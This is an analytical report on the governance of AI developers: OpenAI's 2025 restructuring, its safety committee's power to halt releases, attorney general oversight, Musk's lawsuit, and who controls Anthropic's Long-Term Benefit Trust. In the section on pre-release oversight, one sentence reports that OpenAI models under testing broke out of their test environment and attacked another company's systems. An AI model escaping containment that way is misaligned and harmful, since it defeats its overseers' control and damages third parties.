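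Dismissing a chief executive may have become harder. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an article in an e-commerce newsletter, describes an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Schizer, bylaws from October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors, where a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. The higher threshold alone would not have saved Altman in 2023, because all three outside directors voted against him. Moving the decision to OpenAI Group's board could matter more. If that board refused to dismiss a chief executive, the Foundation would first have to replace its directors, and the delay could be important because the whole crisis in November 2023 lasted only five days.

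### The same people on both boards

A clash between the two boards is hard to imagine at the moment, because seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on OpenAI Group's board when the deal closed. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The people who could appoint and remove the Group's directors were therefore mostly those directors themselves.

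OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, since the directors of 2023 got most of their information from a chief executive they did not trust, and directors who also sit on the company's board see more of the business. But shared directors also become responsible for the company's commercial success. Not For Private Gain warned that if they end up loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power over the company's board would be "effectively meaningless".

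The attorneys general required only a small reduction in the overlap between the two boards. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve on the Foundation's board alone. By September 2026, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named anyone, according to Not For Private Gain. It had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but to both boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

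Directors who sit on both boards must also attend annual training on their separate duties. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. OpenAI Group's board decides whether a director has such a relationship. OpenAI considered all of the directors in October 2025 independent except Altman.

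### Where the mission comes first

The most unusual commitment requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. The rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation and relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a certificate depart from the usual rules on how a board manages a company.

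This rule goes well beyond what the law requires of other public benefit corporations, whose directors may always give some weight to profit. A director of OpenAI Group who votes to release a model because a delay would cost too much money breaks the rule, at least if she admits that was her reason.

Before 2025, however, the mission came first in everything OpenAI did. Now it comes first only on safety and security, and the directors balance it against stockholders' interests on all other questions. The boundary is unclear because OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". Lobbying against a safety law, signing a military contract, or speeding up research because a competitor is ahead could each fall on either side. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying. Presumably the directors will usually decide themselves which kind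 of question they face.

Even when directors consider only the mission on safety questions, they may still choose to release a risky model. A director may sincerely believe that humanity benefits most from getting a powerful model soon, or from OpenAI staying ahead of less careful rivals. The rule forbids her to weigh investors' money against the danger, but she can still weigh the model's benefits against it. In practice, a release that could be defended as good for investors can often be defended as good for the mission too.

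In the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI Group must publish the charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that this was "one of the key concessions". But the promise to stop competing is not in the certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain doubts that it legally binds the company unless it is included there.

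The nonprofit also lost its power to cut Microsoft off from AGI by declaring that OpenAI had reached it. An independent panel of experts must now verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 even if the panel agrees, Fortune reported. To keep AGI off the market, the Foundation would now have to rely on its powers over safety.

### The power to halt a release

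Those powers belong mainly to the Safety and Security Committee. The December 2024 plan gave the nonprofit no role in safety. Under the final terms, the committee is part of the Foundation's board, and it can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks by measures "up to and including halting the release". It can do this even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

That last point means OpenAI's executives can't overrule the committee by showing that a model passed the tests in the company's Preparedness Framework. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, and it did not mention the committee's power to stop a deployment, as Not For Private Gain pointed out.

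The California memorandum also requires OpenAI Group and the Foundation to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Jennings's announcement does not mention this requirement. An approval right is stronger than a power to halt a release, which works only if the committee learns about the release and objects in time. A company that needs approval has to go to the committee first and can't proceed if the committee doesn't respond.

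It is hard to tell how much the right covers, because the memorandum describes it as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and outsiders don't know what that practice was. The committee's authority comes from a board resolution of September 15, 2024. Two years later, OpenAI had published neither the resolution nor the contract. Bonta's office, unlike the public, is entitled to a copy of the contract and of any important amendment, so it can check whether the approval right is as broad as it sounds.

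It is also unclear what the committee can do about a model before its release. The committee oversees safety practices in development and deployment, and "mitigation measures" could well include a pause in training. But the only drastic measure named in the terms is halting a release, and a model can do harm before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

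As the committee's chair, Kolter may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees as an observer. He receives everything the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get on safety and security. These rights help keep the directors from shutting him out, but they help less if executives also withhold information from the directors, as Toner said Altman had done before the board dismissed him. The committee's other members can sit on OpenAI Group's board, but the chair can't.

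OpenAI Group must also give the Foundation reasonable access to research, models and employees free of charge, under a separate contract. The company can't end that contract without the Foundation's consent, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, this is one of the strongest terms in the memorandum. A committee of part-time directors could use it to borrow engineers and run its own tests, though as of September 2026 there was no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

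Most of these powers are safe from investors, who have no vote on the Foundation's board. But the board itself can change the committee's authority, and if the change is material, it only has to tell Bonta's office in advance.

### What the attorneys general get to see

The agreements require OpenAI to keep the two attorneys general informed, because they can do little to stop a decision they learn about only once it is public. Under the California terms, members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group must be available every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI Group must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.

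The 21 days' notice applies to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to its mission, an amendment that reduces the rights of the Class N shares, and a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California. A notice that leaves out required information doesn't count as filed, so it doesn't start the 21-day period. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the transaction at the Foundation's expense.

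Three weeks gives Bonta little time to examine the sale of one of the world's most valuable companies, and the right to be notified does not give him a veto. If he objected, he would have to persuade OpenAI to change the deal or go to court, where the outcome would depend on questions of enforcement that the memorandum only partly settles. Advance notice still helps him considerably, because it is much easier to stop a transaction than to undo it after the money and shares have changed hands. His successors will have the same rights, because the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

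None of this applies to model releases. OpenAI does not have to notify either attorney general before it releases a model, however dangerous, and the committee does not have to report that it considered halting a release and decided against it.

### The Foundation's own stake

The restructuring gave the Foundation 26% of a company worth about $500 billion. The Foundation had started 2025 with about $14 million on hand, and before the deal it had reportedly owned only about 2% of the company, along with a right to profits above the caps. The larger stake benefits its charitable work, but it also means that the Foundation now loses a great deal of money if it uses its power to halt a release.

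Suppose the committee halts a major model and OpenAI's value falls by 10%, from $500 billion to $450 billion. Based on the ownership shares OpenAI reported when the deal closed, its shareholders would split the loss as follows.

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group | Value at $500 billion | Loss if the value falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | $13 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion | $13.5 billion |
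| Staff and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | $23.5 billion |

The Foundation would lose $13 billion, nearly as much as Microsoft. That is more than half of the $25 billion it has promised to spend on curing diseases and protecting against the risks of AI, and about 300 times the $41 million it gave away in 2025. With its old stake of 2%, the same fall would have cost it $1 billion, leaving aside any effect on profits above the caps.

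No director would personally lose any of this money through the Foundation, so the conflict is milder than that of an executive with shares. The rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety and security should in principle exclude the Foundation's loss, since the Foundation is a stockholder like any other. But a conscientious director might get around the rule without noticing. Because the Foundation spends its money on the mission, she can count $13 billion less for medical research as a loss to humanity when weighing a halt, and believe she is considering only the mission.

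The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A tenfold rise from the starting valuation of $500 billion would make the company worth about $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares before then. The Foundation gets more shares the further the price is above the target, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many.

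Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant will lead the Foundation to favour speed over caution, which could bias the committee's decisions on releases. The effect on a single decision is probably small, because a few weeks' delay in 2026 will hardly move the share price in 2040. A disaster that ruined the company would also make the warrant worthless. The concern is more convincing for choices that set OpenAI's course for years, such as whether to slow down its research while competitors carry on. The warrant pays only if OpenAI grows extraordinarily, so a cautious strategy that produced moderate growth would leave the warrant worthless.

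OpenAI presents the Foundation's interest in the company's growth as an advantage. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, argued that the more the company succeeds, the more money the Foundation will have for its philanthropic work. He is right about the money, but he assumes that whatever raises the company's value also serves the mission. The Foundation has the power to halt a release for cases where that assumption is false.

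These sums have grown since. The Foundation held $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to a tax filing reported by the New York Times and summarized in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $27 billion of that was rights to shares, presumably the warrant. In November 2026, OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). New shares have probably reduced the Foundation's percentage, but even with a 20% stake, it would lose $25 billion if that valuation fell by 10%.

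### The argument over whether the control is real

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the deal before and after the attorneys general allowed it. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* asked them to reject an earlier version that would have given the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. The letter argued that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit since at least November 2023, regardless of the nonprofit's formal powers. When the deal closed, the group's co-president, Robert Weissman, likened the Foundation to a corporate foundation that would serve the company's interests. He told the Associated Press that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the company.

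Taken literally, this is overstated. The nonprofit's board did try to impose its judgment when it dismissed Altman, and Kolter testified in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. But the dismissal lasted only five days, which is good evidence for Weissman's broader point that legal control can exist without practical control. The attorneys general could do little about this. They could specify the Foundation's powers, but no agreement with OpenAI could oblige its employees to stay or stop Microsoft from hiring them.

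Not For Private Gain gave a more mixed assessment. It called the outcome "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission, but "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, mainly because of the mission-only rule and the power to halt releases. Its main concern was who would use these powers. If most of the Foundation's directors are loyal to the company, the special shares mainly protect those directors from large stockholders such as Microsoft, and the public gets little from an arrangement that was supposed to serve it.

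Bonta and Jennings both indicated that they would continue to oversee OpenAI. Bonta said that the concessions he secured would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose and put safety first, and that his office would be "keeping a close eye" on the company. Jennings stressed that OpenAI had accepted a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security", and warned that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

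OpenAI replied that the nonprofit remained in control. Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit, said it now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He was less emphatic about control at the Musk trial in 2026. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that OpenAI Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He may only have meant that the Foundation doesn't employ researchers, which is true, but the Foundation also appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can stop its releases.

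## Who can go to court if the public mission is set aside?

Hardly anyone can sue the OpenAI Foundation for neglecting its duty to humanity, although it owes that duty to everyone. Microsoft, by contrast, can sue if OpenAI breaks a contract with it. A court will hear a claim only from someone with standing, a recognised right to bring it, and being one of the eight billion people a charity is meant to benefit is not enough. This limit is reasonable because a charity that anyone could sue would face endless lawsuits from people who disagreed with its decisions. But if nobody could sue, directors could ignore their duties without legal risk, so charity law lets a public official sue on the beneficiaries' behalf.

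### What the attorneys general can still do

For OpenAI, that official is the attorney general of Delaware, and California's attorney general has similar powers. California law gives him "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and protecting the assets of charities, including out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California. OpenAI accepted this description of his role in its 2025 memorandum with him. Either attorney general can act if the other does not.

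When Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued her statement of no objection and Rob Bonta of California made a similar promise, they gave up the chance to stop one transaction, the recapitalization. Bonta's promise depended on full and up-to-date information from OpenAI, so he could argue that it no longer bound him if he found that OpenAI had misled his office. He would still struggle to get the deal undone, because investors have since bought shares in OpenAI Group on the understanding that their returns are uncapped, and a judge would hesitate to take that away.

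The attorneys general can still challenge OpenAI's future actions, because the memorandum preserves both sides' rights in any other transaction or lawsuit. Disputes about the memorandum itself go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI consented to that court in advance, so it could not argue that the case belonged in Delaware.

The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking it, so the attorney general would have to persuade a judge to order a remedy. Some terms would be easy to enforce because a judge could easily tell whether OpenAI had complied, such as the requirement to give 21 days' notice of a change of control. Others would be harder to enforce because they are vague. For example, almost any measure would satisfy OpenAI's promise to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others".

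Money and staff limit what either office can do. Jennings needed outside lawyers, an investment bank and more than a year to review one deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. In California, the memorandum makes the Foundation pay only for the experts who review a transaction that requires notice. If Bonta's office wanted to investigate whether OpenAI, one of the richest companies in the world, was bypassing its Safety and Security Committee, the state would probably have to pay for the investigation itself.

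Each attorney general is also elected by the voters of a single state. Those voters may care about humanity's interest in AI, but they also care about jobs, and OpenAI has reminded Californians of the jobs it provides. The memorandum's opening paragraphs credit the company with thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in economic benefits to the state, and its first numbered term keeps both headquarters in California. None of this has much to do with protecting a charity's assets. An attorney general who considers suing will know that the company could move some of those jobs elsewhere. This doesn't prove that Bonta was lenient with OpenAI, and he and Jennings did obtain real concessions.

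### Musk's attempt to enforce the mission himself

In 1964, California's Supreme Court ruled that people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charitable trust could also sue to enforce it. The court was thinking mainly of trustees and similar insiders. It saw practical problems in relying on the attorney general alone, but still wanted to protect charities from harassment by the general public.

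Elon Musk tried to use this route as a donor. He had co-founded OpenAI and given it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, more than a quarter of all the donations it says it received. He left its board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court and accused Microsoft of knowingly helping them.

Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. A donor creates such a trust by giving property for a specific charitable purpose, and the recipient must then use it for that purpose. A gift to a charity for its general purposes doesn't create one. Musk said he gave his money on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He also claimed fraud and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board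 and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

#### The 2025 injunction ruling

Musk first asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI's conversion while the case went on. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on March 4, 2025. Musk had to show that he was likely to win, but the judge thought it was a "toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

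Other parts of the ruling were less favorable to OpenAI. The judge wrote that if there was a trust, "the balance of equities would certainly tip toward plaintiffs". Fortune (2025) took this as a strong sign that she would, in that case, block OpenAI from leaving nonprofit control. She also agreed that using the public's money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm", as Local News Matters reported, and she offered an early trial on that claim.

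Two months later, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. There is no direct evidence that the ruling caused this decision, but a company about to raise billions of dollars from investors would have had good reason to avoid a structure that a federal judge had suggested she might block.

#### Whether a donor may sue

OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to sue, whatever he had been promised. The judge rejected this argument in January 2026, in a ruling published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The dispute was partly over which edition of the Restatement of Trusts applied. The Restatement is a summary of American trust law that courts often follow. Its 1959 edition barred a trust's settlor, the person who created it, from suing without some special interest of his own, but the 2012 edition lets the settlor sue. OpenAI said California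 had never adopted the change, but the judge found that the state's courts rely on the newer edition.

She also relied on a 2005 case in which a donor had paid for a chair in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, and sued because the university had not appointed a qualified person. The university argued unsuccessfully that only the attorney general could enforce the gift.

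OpenAI also argued that Musk, who made much of his contribution through donor-advised funds, had given up any legal interest in that money. The sponsor of such a fund legally owns the money, and the donor only recommends where it should go. The judge disagreed, partly because so many people give this way that accepting the argument would have made a large number of charitable trusts harder to enforce.

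The ruling established only that Musk could sue over a trust if he proved one existed. California courts don't have to follow it, because it is one federal trial judge's reading of state law.

#### What the evidence showed

The same ruling left a jury to decide whether Musk had attached conditions to his donations. Some of the evidence on OpenAI's intentions was embarrassing for the company. In late 2017, Altman and Brockman assured Musk that they wanted to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. But in private notes from that November, Brockman considered turning it into a "b-corp", a type of for-profit company, and wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". When Microsoft's chief technology officer learned in 2018 that OpenAI was planning a commercial venture, he wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?"

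Musk's record was mixed. In February 2018 he proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", which is hard to reconcile with a firm condition that it stay independent of commerce. OpenAI's lawyers argued at trial that his donations had no conditions, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

The lawsuit also revealed facts about the nonprofit that no attorney general had published. After creating its for-profit arm in 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into it. Under the early profit caps, investors could receive more than $250 billion before any excess went to the nonprofit. Microsoft's three main investments, of $1 billion, $2 billion and $10 billion, entitled it to as much as $92 billion before the last cap began to rise by 20% a year. In 2022, Altman discussed with Microsoft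 a restructuring intended in part to remove the nonprofit "from formal control", almost three years before OpenAI told the public of such a plan.

#### The verdict

The trial took place in Oakland in the spring of 2026 and lasted three weeks. On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form, which was about timing, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that they made no finding on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. The finding on timing defeated Musk's claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury's role was only advisory, but the judge accepted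 its verdict the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

Musk had three years to sue, so he lost if he had discovered the alleged wrong, or should have, before August 2021. He said he had learned its true extent only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. But Altman had sent him a term sheet for the for-profit company in 2018 and a draft of its announcement in 2019. In 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

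Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He dismissed the verdict as a technicality, which is unfair to the jurors. Their finding implies that he knew, or could have found out, enough to sue years earlier, which weakens his story of a secret betrayal. The verdict does not settle whether OpenAI broke a promise to its donors. Musk would have to get the finding on timing overturned before that question could return to a jury. OpenAI could also use the appeal to challenge the ruling on standing.

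#### What is left of private enforcement

Time limits are a particular problem when a charity changes gradually. A donor who sued in 2019 might well have lost for lack of harm, because OpenAI's published rules put the mission first and capped investors' returns. By the time the change was obvious, the deadline for suing had passed. California law gives the attorney general more time, ten years, to enforce a charitable trust. A donor could also argue that a new breach, such as the Foundation's surrender of its special shares, restarted the time limit.

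However, few people could make that argument. The Foundation is now so rich that it hardly needs donations, so it has little reason to take on new donors who could sue. Its directors could probably sue one another, since the 1964 ruling was meant for insiders like them. But when the restructuring closed, all but one of them also sat on the company's board.

Private plaintiffs may also have their own motives. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that the second phase of Musk's lawsuit consisted largely of competition claims, some by xAI, and that OpenAI called the case part of an "ongoing pattern of harassment". Musk would have gained from damaging OpenAI even if he was right about the law. But few people without such an interest would pay for years of litigation on humanity's behalf.

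### Who can hold Anthropic's trustees to their purpose

Anthropic is not a charity, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries who could sue. Morley and colleagues, who helped design the Trust, wrote in 2023 that under the trust agreement the company can enforce the Trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough share of the company for long enough. They based this on Delaware's purpose trust statute and did not mention a role for an attorney general.

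The size of the share and the length of the period were still unknown three years later. Anthropic had still not published the agreement in early October 2026 (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The company was then rearranging its share classes for its stock market listing and may have changed the enforcement clause too, so the 2023 description is a guide to the original design but may not match the current terms.

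Stockholders also hold the right to sue over Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Under the Delaware Code, they can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. At OpenAI Group, which is not listed, a 2% stake would cost about $25 billion at the valuation reported in November 2026. A person harmed by an AI model might have an ordinary claim for her own injuries, but she could not use this rule to enforce either company's public purpose.

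The obvious worry about the trust agreement is that only stockholders, whom the Trust is supposed to restrain, can enforce it. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic pursues both profit and its mission. Suppose they elect directors who keep a profitable model off the market for a year. Stockholders who lost money could argue in court that the trustees had neglected profit. If the trustees instead allowed the release of a dangerous model, the people it endangered could not argue in court that the trustees had neglected the mission.

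Defenders of the clause reply that such provisions are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the Trust's own rules. This is largely convincing. Someone must be able to enforce a trust without beneficiaries, or the trustees could do as they liked. A right to enforce the agreement is also much weaker than a right to give the trustees orders, since stockholders would have to prove a breach, not just that a decision was expensive. Because the Trust's purpose explicitly includes the public interest, trustees who had studied a danger and acted on it would have a strong defence.

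But a breach is hard to define when the rule is to combine profit with the good of humanity. Even a weak lawsuit would take up the trustees' time and might make them more cautious about using their powers. The clause also does nothing about trustees who are too passive. The company is unlikely to sue them, because it would be suing them for failing to restrain it. Some stockholders might sue, such as employees who joined Anthropic because of its mission, if they held enough shares to qualify.

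The lawyers' wording suggests that Delaware law allowed Anthropic to choose these enforcers but did not require it to. Anthropic could perhaps have added someone with no stake in its profits, such as a former trustee or an independent safety organisation. Stockholders may rarely need to sue. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the more serious concern that they can overrule or change the Trust if enough of them agree. Such a vote would not require them to prove that the trustees had done anything wrong.

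## Who are the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and who can change its rules?

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust had four voting trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. A fifth seat was empty. The trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. They own no Anthropic shares and choose their own successors, so investors have few direct ways to pressure them. But the Trust's rules have always let other people overrule the trustees in some circumstances, and Anthropic did not publish the full rules until October 2026.

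### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

Anthropic's 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic had law professors and outside lawyers look for weaknesses in the design, then replaced the committee with the Trust, which was set up under Delaware law.

The trustees must make sure that Anthropic pursues both profit and its public purpose, so their task is broader than safety. The public purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trustee who believed that Anthropic should stop building AI altogether would find it hard to act on that belief under these terms.

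A purpose trust suits this task better than an ordinary or charitable trust. An ordinary trust needs identifiable beneficiaries, and "humanity" is too vague a group for a court to work with. A charitable trust can benefit the public at large, but Anthropic's Trust must also respect stockholders' interest in profit, which would probably disqualify it. Charitable status would also have put the trustees under an attorney general's supervision, as OpenAI's nonprofit already is.

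Five voting trustees make the Trust's decisions. The administrative trustee is a Delaware trust institution whose few powers serve to keep the Trust under Delaware law, according to Morley and colleagues. The voting trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), which cites the company's stock market filing. They elect directors and also advise the board and executives on the risks and benefits of AI. These roles can conflict, because a trustee needs the executives' goodwill to be a useful adviser and may lose it by electing directors who oppose them.

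### Who has served

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected new ones in consultation with the company. Each term lasts one year, but trustees can serve any number of terms, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on the final prospectus.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
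| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 | Before October 2026 |
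| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 | Before October 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of California's Supreme Court | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist, Harvard University | October 2026 | |

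Only Shah remains of the first five trustees, and the Trust has been slow to fill empty seats. In 2024, a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* called it "pretty concerning" that the Trust had not replaced Matheny or Christiano. The next new trustee, Fontaine, joined in June 2025. The Trust therefore had at most three voting members for more than a year, during which it was due to gain the right to elect a majority of the board.

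The Trust again had only three members between August and October 2026, while Anthropic was preparing its listing. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company's plans included a special class of employee stock to break ties on some corporate questions. If the trustees decide such matters by majority, two people could have settled the Trust's position on changes that would affect its power for years.

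Cuéllar's departure is the most awkward. When he joined in January 2026, Anthropic stressed that new trustees have no financial stake in the company. Seven months later he left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even without owning shares. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar favoured them as a trustee, and someone who knows the company's mission well may be a sensible choice for the job. But the rules evidently allowed him to move straight into it. A waiting period of a year or two would remove most of the temptation to please executives, with few drawbacks.

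The ban on owning shares is otherwise quite strict. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it wrote that trustees "hold no equity in Anthropic", whereas its executives and most of its staff gain if the company's value rises. Anthropic did not mention trustees' pay when it introduced the Trust in 2023. A large fee would give trustees a reason to want another term, though a modest one would hardly matter to people with careers like these.

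### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic described the Trust as an experiment and wanted to be able to correct its mistakes. Under the original rules, three combinations of people could change the Trust in important ways:

- the trustees together with the stockholders
- the trustees together with the company's directors, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board
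- a sufficiently large majority of the stockholders alone

Morley and colleagues called the stockholders' power to act alone a "failsafe" against the trustees. Anthropic argued that few people get such a structure right the first time, but that a safe design must also be hard to undo when the stakes are high. It compromised by raising the required majority as the Trust gained power. In 2023, neither the company nor its lawyers disclosed the percentages.

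Longterm Wiki, a website that uses a language model to write its fact checks, puts the failsafe's threshold at 75% of voting power in the early years and 85% later. Its entries give different dates for the increase, either November 2024 or a year after that. At 85%, stockholders with just over 15% of the votes could block a change, so the failsafe would have been hard to use against a Trust with even modest stockholder support.

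The Trust's rules could also be changed by another route, which under the later version required approval from holders of 75% of the founders' voting stock. If the seven founders held equal stakes, at least six would have had to agree. The founders therefore had a special say over the Trust well before the 2026 listing gave them a majority of the general stockholder vote.

The AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that changing the certificate's section on the Trust's stock also required the approval of both the stockholders and 75% of the board, or four directors on a five-member board. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, at least two of them would have had to vote to weaken it. Directors don't have to vote as the trustees wish, so they might have agreed, but stockholders could not have relied on it.

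Stockholders may have been able to bypass the board by changing the trust agreement, since Morley and colleagues mentioned no board vote for the failsafe. In early October 2026, loops found nothing in the current certificate that would let stockholders override the Trust. Even converting the Trust's special share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent. Any power to dismantle the Trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

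*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the agreement on October 26, 2026, as one of 33 exhibits to its registration statement. The Trust keeps much of its 2023 design, including five seats, one-year terms and trustees who elect their successors, now explicitly by majority vote. Its special share has no expiry date, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In 2023, the trustees had to consult the directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views. Zinner describes a duty to give the board's Nominating and Governance Committee advance notice.

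The biggest change is in who can overrule the trustees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders can do it if the employees join them. Outside investors seem to have lost the power to do it alone. All the Class A shares, including those on sale to the public, carry 49.9% of the general vote, so outsiders can't win it against the founders. Amazon and Google own large stakes, but their shares carry no general vote.

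One way to overrule the trustees applies only to the "designated" director, one of the four they elect. If the Trust elects this director, or removes her without accusing her of misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and leave the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. The trustees therefore have the final word on only three of the board's seven seats.

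This gives Anthropic's employees a formal version of the power OpenAI's staff used in November 2023, when they threatened to leave unless Altman returned. A vote is less disruptive than a mass resignation, and some of Anthropic's staff joined because of its mission and might side with the trustees. But most employees, like the founders, have a financial interest in the company's growth. If the trustees wanted to hold back a valuable product, the people who could overrule them would be among those who stood to lose the most money. The new rules therefore protect the trustees much better against outside investors than against Anthropic's own leaders.

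### The dispute over secrecy

Stein-Perlman had argued in 2024 that the Trust might be powerless. Like Fried and Reiter, he worried that the failsafe would deter the trustees even if stockholders never used it. Outsiders could not tell how serious the threat was without knowing the percentages. He suspected that a few large investors, such as Amazon and Google, could make up much of the required majority. He asked Anthropic to publish the agreement, or at least to let an independent auditor read it and report an impression.

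He also took the secrecy as a bad sign, since he could not think of a reason to hide the terms unless they made Anthropic look bad. This inference is weak, because private companies rarely publish agreements with their stockholders, and their lawyers tend to advise against disclosing more than the law requires. But Anthropic had publicly cited the Trust as a reason to trust the company, so it was reasonable to ask for evidence.

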